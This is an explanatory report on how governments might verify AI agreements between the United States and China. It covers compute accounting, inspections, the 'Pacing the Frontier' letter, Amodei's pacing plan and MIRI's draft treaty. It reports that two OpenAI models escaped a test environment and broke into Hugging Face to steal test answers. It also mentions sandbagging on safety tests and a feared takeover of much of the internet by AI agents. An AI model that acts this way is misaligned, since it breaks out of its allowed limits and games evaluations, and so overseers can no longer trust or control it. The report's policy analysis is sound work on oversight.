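# Verifying that other countries follow AI rules: research programmes and the case of China

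## What a government would have to check, and why

Verification means gathering evidence that another party is keeping to an agreed rule. Countries have long used it in arms control. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states declare about their nuclear material. Since about 2023, a small number of researchers have been studying whether a government that limits its own AI developers could use similar methods to check whether rival governments limit theirs. China is the most important rival for the United States, and the two governments scheduled talks on AI risks for September 2026. They have no agreement limiting advanced AI so far, and most methods for verifying such an agreement exist only as designs.

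### Why restraint needs evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND that has not been peer reviewed, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example. Some AI systems would make it easier for terrorists to get weapons of mass destruction unless their developers secured them properly. One state makes its companies secure these systems and another does not. The first state still faces the danger from the second state's systems, and it has also weakened its own AI industry. A government that foresees this will hesitate to act first.

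In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, raised the same worry about a current proposal. The month before, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" AI development, meaning to deliberately limit its speed, especially where AI systems do the research themselves. The Institute thinks Washington could perhaps enforce such limits at home today by threatening legal action, without any new technology. But limits on American companies alone may put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

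*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain what verification is for. Two states would rather both hold back than both race, but each does best if it races while the other holds back. They race if they face this choice only once, but restraint can last if they face it repeatedly, provided each can detect a breach and respond to it.

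How fast they must detect it depends on what a breach is worth. Let R be what a state gains per month when both hold back, P what it gains when both race, and T what it gains while it races in secret. If the secret lasts k months and the other side races from then on, cheating does not pay as long as

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a state puts on next month relative to this one. With made-up values of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5, and checks that expose a breach within six months are good enough. Raise T to 50 and the time allowed shrinks to about twelve days. So anyone who expects a secret lead in AI to be decisive will demand much better verification than someone who expects a modest commercial gain, even if they agree on everything else.

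The history of arms control roughly fits this pattern. States held off from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until negotiators had worked out how to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification procedure, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues expect that states may want to be highly certain that others are following AI rules, given AI's potential strategic value.

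### Watching, checking and punishing

Monitoring is broader than verification. An analyst who studies satellite photographs of a new data centre is monitoring, whether or not its owner has promised anything. If the owner has promised to build no more than ten, and the analyst counts the buildings against that promise, the same work becomes verification. (Some authors, Harack and colleagues among them, use the one word for both.)

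Enforcement is the response to a breach. In the nuclear case, the IAEA reports an apparent violation and leaves the response to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. For AI, Baker and colleagues list responses ranging from sanctions and export controls to cyberattacks and military strikes. Some mechanisms both prove compliance and enforce it, such as a chip that refuses to run forbidden work. If the checking side finds something odd, Baker and colleagues suggest that, before any punishment, it first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site or company, then demand more intrusive access. In an emergency, it would demand that suspect data centres shut down during the investigation.

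A government can order its own companies to hand over documents, protect employees who report violations, and take offenders to court. It has none of these powers over a foreign company, and the foreign government may itself be hiding violations. Even if a company breaks the rules on its own, other countries still have to work out whether its government knew. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose a duty to report breaches, so that a government that could reasonably have noticed one and said nothing would look complicit.

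A treaty could still build on domestic supervision. International civil aviation bodies assess whether each state has put the common standards into its own law. Harack and colleagues describe a similar scheme for AI, in which national regulators supervise the companies and outsiders assess the regulators. A government being checked would probably like this because it keeps foreigners further from its secrets, but the government doing the checking would probably prefer to look for itself because the information is more reliable.

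### Why compute

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Training sets the weights. It starts with a long phase called pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is the use of the trained model, for example to answer a question. Pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference each take an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers run on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. When Harack and colleagues wrote, training the largest models took tens of thousands of leading chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

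Computing power, or compute, is the ingredient of AI that outsiders can see most easily. Baker and colleagues compare the ingredients by how specific each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Algorithms are fairly specialised, but they fit on a small drive, as does training data. Electricity leaves big traces, but it powers everything else too. Researchers work on many things and can change jobs. High-end AI chips are both fairly specialised and bulky, so inspectors can count them without prying into much unrelated activity.

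The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that compute can be measured, that its owner can stop others from using it, and that its supply is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

None of this tells an inspector what the chips are doing. A building full of processors looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a successor model. Compute also misses small activities. Baker and colleagues deal only with work on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and they concede that a leading model might be dangerous at a smaller scale than that. (Thresholds set in compute also wear away as training methods improve, which is one of the main arguments against relying on them.)

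### Four tasks, and one rule to try them on

Nuclear inspectors ask whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues started from those two questions. They added a third, whether the declared work actually obeys the rule, and they split the question of completeness in two, which gives four tasks:

1. Accuracy: confirm that the declared models and outputs came about as the checked side claims.
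2. Properties: confirm that those models, and the data and code behind them, have the features that the rule requires.
3. Accounting: confirm that the declarations cover all large-scale use of the known data centres.
4. Hidden sites: confirm that no large data centres or collections of chips exist outside the declarations.

If all four hold, the checked side has nowhere left to break the rule on a large scale. The declarations would have to include model weights, training data and code, the things AI companies guard most closely. Baker and colleagues assume that special technology would let the checking side test this material without seeing it.

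A simple example of a rule a government would have to check is that certain data centres may run inference but not train models. The Institute for Progress suggests a similar rule as a practice agreement for testing verification tools.

A government would first have to check that the operator's records are accurate. These records show which model ran, on which chips and with what inputs and outputs. An operator that wanted to cheat would record a training run as customer service, so the government needs some way to test the entries, such as running a sample again. The task is easier when the rule is a ban on some kind of AI development. Baker and colleagues point out that checking such a ban does not require proof of which model answered which customer. It can be enough to know how much compute went into development and how much went elsewhere. Cloud companies might classify the work on their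 machines, or engineers might lock the chips into small fixed groups that are impractical for training.

Even if the records are honest, a government has to check whether the work they describe counts as inference. Much of reinforcement learning consists of a model attempting tasks, and each attempt is inference. An operator could generate millions of attempts in a data centre restricted to inference, send them to another data centre, and update the weights there. It could also use the restricted centre to write training data and design experiments, which the Institute for Progress lists as AI research other than training. The operator could report all of this truthfully. Baker and colleagues warn of this kind of breach, in which the inspected party openly declares something forbidden and hopes that nobody notices. Whoever drafts the rule has to decide which of these uses it allows.

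Accounting means comparing the chip-hours a data centre had available with those its records show it used. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If accurate records of inference account for 15 million of them, the remaining 6.6 million equal about 3,000 chips running for the whole period, which is enough to count as large-scale in Baker and colleagues' sense. Those chips may have stood idle when demand fell at night, or they may have trained a model. Chips rarely reach their theoretical speed, and about half of it is common in training, so an operator can also hide computing capacity by understating how efficiently its chips run.

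The remaining problem is hidden sites. As worded, the rule covers only "these data centres", so a state could obey it while training models elsewhere. The rule is pointless without a companion rule against large-scale training at other sites, which someone then has to look for. These could be separate buildings, undeclared halls inside known ones, or sites abroad. The Institute for Progress reports a White House claim that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on American chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A ban on training at sites in China would not have covered that run.

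A state that intends to cheat will choose the violation that the verifier is least likely to detect. If the chance of detection is 90% for a false record, a forbidden property or an unexplained chip-hour but 30% for a hidden site, the chance of catching a rational cheat is about 30%, and money spent on improving the 90% rates is largely wasted. The exception is a state that splits its violation. If the limit is 4,000 chips, it could secretly run 3,000 in a known data centre and 3,000 more in a hidden one, staying under the limit in each place. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, for example by setting the threshold for each verification task at half the overall limit.

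### Which rules are easier to check

A rough ranking of the possible rules, from easy to hard to verify, follows from how many of the four tasks a rule involves, how much compute a breach would use, and whether compliance is a matter of fact or of motive. Neither Baker and colleagues nor the Institute for Progress gives such a ranking.

| Example rule | What the checking side must find out | Tasks involved |
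|---|---|---|
| A cap on the chips that a state owns | How many chips exist and where | Hidden sites |
| A cap on training compute, or inference only at named sites | How much work went into training | Accounting and hidden sites, with a lighter form of accuracy and properties |
| A safety test before large-scale release | Whether the tested model is the one in use, and whether others escaped the test | All four |
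| No training on a class of dangerous data | Whether any of that data went in | All four, in fine detail |
| Reinforcement learning only for safety purposes | Why the developer ran it | All four, with no agreed test for the required property |

A cap on chip ownership involves the fewest tasks, because a government would not have to check what the chips are used for. It is also the bluntest rule in the table, and its one task may be the hardest to complete against a determined state.

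A cap on training compute is more precise and still gives verifiers a number to check. For a standard language model, the number of operations in a training run (FLOP) is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about two weeks of work for 10,000 chips each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is hard to hide in the records of a data centre that accounts for its chips. It is harder to decide what counts as one run, because developers can spread training over several data centres. As Harack and colleagues note, verifiers have to work out whether jobs at different places and times belong to the same model. A cap on the combined compute of all training would avoid this problem.

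When a rule requires a safety test, the quality of the test also matters. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must measure how far a new model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it at scale. The verifier has to know that the tested model is the one customers use. It will want to keep its questions secret so that the developer can't prepare the model for them, but the developer will worry that secret questions could extract its technology. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" eases that worry. Even a genuine pass may mean little, though, because a model can perform below its real ability in a test. Harack and colleagues list this problem, called sandbagging, among those still open. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques for examining a model's inner workings inadequate for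 proving anything reliably to another party.

Rules about small quantities are even harder to verify. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify a rule on 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily a rule on all of it, because a developer can break the stricter rule with very little compute. This is a particular problem in biology, where the data of concern may be a tiny fraction of the total.

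A rule that permits reinforcement learning only if it aims at alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, would be among the hardest to verify. The Institute for Progress lists it among possible practice agreements but says it "may be impossible to verify in principle", even if a trusted AI auditor has to approve each run. The records of a run contain the tasks, the scoring program, and the weights before and after, but not the developer's purpose. Training a model to follow long instructions faithfully could make it easier to supervise and better at AI research, and the developer may want both. Harack and colleagues leave agreements about intentions out of their report because, they argue, only observable conduct can be verified. Negotiators could replace the purpose with something observable, such as a list of permitted scoring programs or a limit on how much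 a model may improve at research tasks. Compliance could then be checked, at least in theory, but a developer could respect the list and still get most of what the rule was meant to prevent.

### Agreements within reach, and out of it

Limits on training and release are only one kind of agreement that states might make about AI. Harack and colleagues sort the possible agreements into five families and assess whether each could be verified at the time of writing, and whether it could be after five years of serious effort. They judged that transfers of knowledge, or of resources such as chips, were already verifiable, provided that the giving state can accept the risk of misuse. Joint projects to which states contribute resources were also verifiable, since the members of a common institution normally see what it does. Arrangements to detect and respond to AI emergencies were not verifiable,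 and it was uncertain whether five years of effort would change that.

Regulations fall into two groups. For rules on what data centres compute, which include every example in the table above except the cap on chip ownership, the verdict goes from "no" to "yes". The authors reach this verdict while deliberately making pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve fast, that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. One scheme they consider feasible would put purpose-built checking devices into data centres and send the sensitive analysis to a neutral facility that both sides have inspected and jointly control.

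For detailed rules on AI in mobile weapons, the verdict improves only from "very limited" to "limited". Drones are harder to check than data centres, which stay in one place and whose owners can let in a device with one narrow function. A drone moves and may carry a small model on its own chip. Anyone who examines its software closely enough to check a rule also learns how it fights, which few armed forces would accept. Baker and colleagues face a related limit, because small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military purpose, and a system built to track thousands of chips would miss it. Harack and colleagues therefore put more weight on rules about how states produce powerful AI than on rules about how they use it. They compare this with agreements on coal and steel, which have proved more robust than agreements on tanks.

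Their "yes" for data centres is a forecast that depends on governments choosing to do the work. A year after they published it, the Institute for Progress still described the technology as immature and said that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on it. Experts also disagree widely about whether AI hardware can have built-in checks that rival states could rely on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that estimates ranged from tens of millions of dollars and two years, at the optimistic end, to the view that it cannot work at all.

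## The case for verified agreements: develop tools first, or send inspectors now

Some people who want the United States and China to limit AI under a verified agreement think the verification tools are missing, and that governments should pay for them now so that they work before a crisis. Others think inspectors could do much of the job today, but that states lack the political will to let them in. The disagreement affects whether a government should first fund engineers or negotiate access to data centres.

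### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The AI company employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* pointed out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

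Days before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The letter had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, when akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day. Willison, a software blogger, later put the number at 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces a count that puts the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though these shares are rough because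 the staff totals come from LinkedIn. The letter is good evidence that many senior people at these companies want the option of slowing down, but weaker evidence about what a typical employee thinks.

The text does not contain the words "verification" or "China". The signers did not define pacing, say what should trigger it, or name who would decide. thezvi thinks they were right to be ambiguous, because people could then sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is. In their own comments, the signers disagree widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who signed as "viemccoy" opposes stopping. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, came closest to discussing verification when he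 called for the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". He thinks this is urgent because many experts find it plausible that AI will start to improve itself explosively within two years.

These differences affect which tools to build. An inspector can confirm compliance with a ban on large-scale AI work by checking that a data centre is switched off, but can't use that method to check that the same data centre is doing research at half speed.

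The letter immediately drew two objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves, and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said that the companies "could just stop". The signers reply to Sinofsky that no company can risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found that this view was spreading among AI leaders. The letter's only answer to Catalini is the word "international". Any good answer has to include some way of knowing whether China is waiting.

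### Why pacing needs finer tools than pausing

The Institute for Progress also found the word "pacing" vague, so it proposed a definition. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer. The Institute thinks AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today.

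Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and uses 6,000 of them for automated research. Under the Institute's kind of pacing, the company might cut that to 2,000 and use the other 4,000 to serve customers. The number of chips would stay the same, and electricity use might barely change. To check that the company had made the switch, a foreign government would have to distinguish research from customer use without learning how the research works, which it cannot reliably do today. Cruder methods can show whether the chips are running at all. This is why the Institute argues that, without targeted verification, pacing can only mean pausing. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, that their preferred kind of pacing "will be impossible to implement" unless preparation starts now.

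The Institute wants options other than a pause because it expects more advanced AI to bring growth and new medicines. It also fears that if something goes badly wrong first, frightened politicians will choose a blunt measure, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also deprive other users of computing power. Better tools would give politicians a milder option. The Institute wants government, industry and philanthropy to develop these tools through a consortium, AIVEC. It favours this work even though Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm.

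The claim that pacing AI development can only mean pausing it is a little too strong. States could cap total training compute at some level above today's, which would slow development without halting it. Inspectors could check the cap by accounting for chip-hours, without judging each experiment's purpose. But a cap on training would miss much of what worries the signers, because AI agents can do a great deal of research through inference alone. The Institute's argument is therefore stronger for limits on automated research than for limits on training.

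### China in Amodei's plan

Two months after he signed the letter, Amodei set out his own three-step plan for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, every leading AI company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

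China determines how far the second step can go. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply to Amodei, explains his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If the lead is eight months, a slowdown that delays them by ten months puts China ahead. Amodei writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He thinks the Chinese projects would risk building AI that does not do what its developers intend, which American companies are trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided this, he expects China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

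On this view, as long as nobody can verify what China is doing, a slowdown for caution can last no longer than the lead over China. A verified agreement would remove that limit, because both sides could slow down by a year or more without either overtaking the other. But because Amodei fears a secret Chinese lead so much, the agreement would have to expose cheating very quickly.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the grave danger more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A better model does not produce drones without factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers. If Bauschard is right that most leads would be narrow and short, an agreement could tolerate slower and less certain checks than Amodei would want.

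According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would begin negotiations with China by seeking narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A more ambitious agreement could put a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He considers a full pause unlikely because it would be extremely hard to verify. He also supports chip export controls and other measures to widen the American lead, which he thinks could give both sides more room to negotiate limits after three to five years.

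The order of these agreements follows what governments might be willing to sign, not what they could check. A rule that developers must test models before release is modest, but it involves all four verification tasks, from checking records to searching for hidden sites. Amodei compares the speed limit to SALT, the Cold War talks in which the superpowers capped their missiles. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. The piece offers another precedent, the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty's negotiators left out underground tests because they could not detect them from a distance. If AI negotiators followed that example, they would start with what is largest and most visible, such as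 chip stocks and giant training runs. Rules on these would be closer to the pause at the top of Amodei's ladder than to the modest agreements at the bottom.

In November, Amodei (2026) made the speed limit more concrete in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists speed limits among five principles for legislation. Anthropic also adopted a small version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, compares this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short and thinks that development has to stop altogether.

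A waiting period is easier to check than a rate of progress because it has a start date, an end date and a forbidden activity. But someone has to know when training ended and what every copy of the model did in the following weeks. An evaluator inside the company might find this out, but a foreign government relying on satellites could not. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants evaluators to have desks, access badges and company laptops, with permissions mostly comparable to those of the company's own risk teams. He calls embedded evaluators the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable, so even the best-known plan for pacing relies domestically more on people with access than on new technology.

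### Inspectors in place of instruments

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think the same approach could work between states. MIRI is an American non-profit that studies how advanced AI might escape human control. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart concede that many of the ideal verification methods are not yet technically feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. They conclude that states with enough political will could verify ambitious agreements without waiting for the technology to mature.

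Suppose the checking side wants to know whether 10,000 chips are training a model. With mature technology, each chip might produce a signed statement about its workload, and nobody would have to enter the building. Without it, inspectors could compare serial numbers with a register, see how the chips are connected, put up cameras, read the job records and question the engineers. Each step would give them more evidence but also show them more of what the operator wants to keep secret. Much of the missing technology's value would therefore be in protecting the checked side's secrets. If that side is willing to give up some secrecy, the checking side can manage with less technology.

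Scher and Thiergart's qualifier "often" is important, because access to a known data centre will not reveal an unknown one. False records that look right can also fool inspectors, and checking the records by rerunning some of the work takes trusted machines as well as permission. Access works best for simple questions, such as how many chips there are and whether they are switched on.

MIRI wants AI development to stop, so it mostly wants answers to simple questions. Its president, Nate Soares, reviewed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter clause by clause, in comments that thezvi reprinted. He welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time but called the letter soft-pedalling. He thinks human security measures will be futile once AI seriously starts improving itself. Someone who believes that has little use for a tool that distinguishes fast automated research from slow. thezvi found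 parts of the criticism too harsh and argued that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI published the full text of a possible agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from creating artificial superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) until developers could do so safely. People could keep using today's AI models. The main limits on new models are below. An H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and post-training means further training of an existing model.

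| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed, with advance notice and monitoring |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

These limits are strict. Training the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes six times the FLOP that the draft allows. A data centre with 10,000 chips, running at the chip speed assumed there, would reach the banned amount after about 56 hours. Inspectors who came once a month could easily miss such a run, so they would have to stay on site or leave monitoring equipment behind.

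By the same arithmetic, a cluster at the 16-chip limit would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so its owner could hardly break the main ban with it. But it would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² in two weeks and the post-training ban's threshold of 10²³ in under five months. Someone could therefore still break the agreement by using a small unmonitored cluster to improve an existing model, and could do it faster by linking several clusters.

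Under the draft, governments would first find the large chip clusters on their territory and gather them into declared sites while inspectors from the coalition watched. The inspectors would then monitor what the chips do, and others would monitor chip production so that new chips do not go untracked. If the inspectors could not tell whether some chips were doing forbidden work, the operator would have to switch those chips off, and the inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

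MIRI's switch-off rule addresses immature verification technology. If a tool needed for verification doesn't exist yet, the country being checked loses the use of its chips until someone builds it, whereas most proposals would leave the country doing the checking uncertain. The rule would give operators a strong reason to help develop verification, since it would let them turn their machines back on.

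Because better training methods make limits on compute less effective, the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Access for inspectors helps least with this ban, because a researcher can work on a better training method with a laptop and a few chips. Inspectors would depend on things like interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The drafters admit that advances in AI could weaken the agreement.

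They concede other drawbacks. The world would go without some beneficial AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Verification could expose sensitive information, and the AI industry and financial markets would suffer. The agreement would also create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though the drafters think the present course creates more. They accept these drawbacks because they believe racing towards superintelligence is even more dangerous. Readers who think superintelligence is far off, or that developers will manage to control it, will probably find the drawbacks far too great to accept.

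### The first year under each plan

If the two governments reached an agreement tomorrow and followed the tools-first approach, the data centre with 10,000 chips could carry on much as before. Its owner could start training the model with 100 billion weights and finish in about two weeks. The governments might promise to prevent AI from helping with biological weapons and to test models before release, but at first each would have to take the other's word for much of this. Meanwhile, engineers would try out verification tools at test sites. These sites need not contain anything secret, so rivals would learn little about each other's AI. American companies that adopted Amodei's first step would show a great deal to their embedded evaluators, but those evaluators would not work for the Chinese government.

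Under MIRI's draft, the data centre could keep answering customers with existing models, as long as inspectors could tell it was doing nothing else. It could train small models after giving notice, but it could not train the model with 100 billion weights. The inspectors would learn where the country keeps its large clusters and how many chips they contain, which may reveal something about its armed forces. They would also see records of how the chips were used and, for training runs that require notice, details of the work itself.

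The country with the better models has more to lose from this exposure to foreign inspectors. Amodei wants stronger protection against the theft of American models, and inspections would let more outsiders in. The country that is behind has less technology to protect, but it might have to reveal smuggled chips or how few chips it has.

The tools-first plan thus leaves the largest training runs untouched in the first year. MIRI's plan would stop them immediately at known sites, but it would also make hidden sites more valuable, because even a modest secret project could take the lead once everyone else has stopped. Amodei's doubt that anyone could verify a pause is reasonable for hidden sites, although a pause is the easiest rule to verify at sites inspectors can enter.

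### Whether the tools will come in time

The main worry about developing tools first is that AI may improve faster than the tools do. The Institute for Progress notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. In an Oxford report, Harack and colleagues expected that it would take five years of serious effort to become able to verify rules on data centres. If that effort began in 2026, the tools would be ready in 2031, three years after the date those leaders gave.

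The dates are uncertain, though. The Institute for Progress also cites a simple forecast by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI automates over 99% of AI research tasks only by 2032. As of August 2026, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI progress. If AI develops on this slower timeline, the verification tools might be ready just in time.

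Supporters of tools reply that the danger of being late is a reason to start. thezvi argues that if the world ever needs to slow down, there will be no time left to prepare. The Institute for Progress adds that it has chosen measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research turns out to be harmless. These are good arguments for funding the work, but they don't show that it will finish in time. Amodei proposes slowing down now, within the American lead, and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but that would fill only part of a three-year gap. He also fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, but the room for negotiation he hopes for would open up only in three to five years. If he is right about the danger, governments will need something to use before the tools are ready, and inspectors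 are the obvious candidate.

### Whether anyone would let the inspectors in

MIRI's plan has the opposite weakness, because inspections intrusive enough to work may be too intrusive for any great power to accept. The Trump administration has argued that international AI governance would hobble the United States against China, though The Next Web, which reported this, said the stance might be softening. The president called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay, according to The New Indian Express. China has accepted foreign inspectors in some fields and refused them in others.

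MIRI admits that the political will for its agreement does not exist yet, but argues that will can change, whereas a plan that waits for immature technology depends on research that may fail. Events in the summer of 2026 offer some evidence that political will can change. Nolan reports that the Hugging Face break-in seems to have alarmed many people inside and outside the AI companies, and rival companies backed the same letter within days. But the letter's signers asked for tools, and many of them would probably object to Chinese inspectors in their own data centres. A worse incident might change their minds, but it might also make each government more determined to win the race.

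The draft's switch-off rule addresses states' worries about secrets in a different way. An operator that doesn't want inspectors to study its work can turn off its chips, which reveal very little without power. That makes inspections easier to accept, but only for a state that can do without those chips while they are off. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, so the rule would be a greater burden on the United States.

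## The case against relying on verification with China

Both plans in the previous section assume that a verified agreement with China would be worth having. Sceptics doubt this, some because they expect China to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim in the *Journal of Policy & Strategy* that Beijing favours international arms control on AI because it "intends to cheat and use the tools to create differentiated advantage".

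This claim about motive is a weaker objection than it seems, because verification is meant for partners who might cheat. The case for it depends on whether checks can make cheating not worth the risk. The more serious critics argue that they can't, that the checks would expose too many secrets, or that the United States would be safer with a longer lead over China.

### What inspectors see besides the answer

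Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses L if the other side catches it. If p is the chance that the other side does, cheating pays when

(1 − p)G > pL,

which is the same as p < G / (G + L). With made-up values of G = 10 and L = 30, cheating stops paying once p reaches 25%. That is a fairly low bar, even though p has to be the chance of detection on whichever route the checks cover worst. But for a state that expects a secret lead in AI to be worth 90, the bar is 75%, and for one that expects 270 it is 90%.

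Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states usually don't give each other enough access to verify an agreement, though in principle they could. An inspector who can see forbidden weapons can also see where the defences are weak. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm, and the other may respond by attacking it or arming too. For an agreement to hold, inspectors need enough access to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned (the security requirement). Sometimes the least access that would reassure one state is more than the other can safely give, so no deal is possible even though both would be better off with one.

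The table extends the example with invented figures. Suppose the inspected state will walk away if the harm it suffers from losing secrets exceeds 6.

| Access | Chance of detection | Cost in secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 10% | 0 |
| Announced visits to count chips | 20% | 1 |
| Job records and interviews with engineers | 40% | 4 |
| Entry anywhere, at any time | 90% | 15 |

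If cheating would gain 10, records and interviews are enough, and their burden of 4 is tolerable. If it would gain 90, only unrestricted entry catches more than the required 75% of breaches, and its burden of 15 rules out a deal. A monitoring device that caught 80% of breaches with a burden of 3 would make the deal possible again. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends on how valuable the state thinks a secret lead is, and on whether engineers can build such a device.

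Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods of arms competition that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships, because these took years to build in open shipyards and ordinary spying could track them. They failed to limit air and land forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, so France wanted inspections, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, even though investigators later established that it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him, and the United States reportedly did penetrate the UN inspection body.

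War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies this account to AI, along with work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on dual-use (civilian and military) technology. The problem is worst when a state's own intelligence can't establish compliance and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side. A data centre fits this description well. It is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but easier to repurpose than an aircraft factory.

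Verification is also harder when a technology is widely used, because inspections can reveal unrelated information. Civilian and military nuclear plants can look alike, but they are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little else. Military and civilian AI models are harder to tell apart because they run on similar chips and code. They are also less isolated, since a company's data centres may serve banks, hospitals and the army at once.

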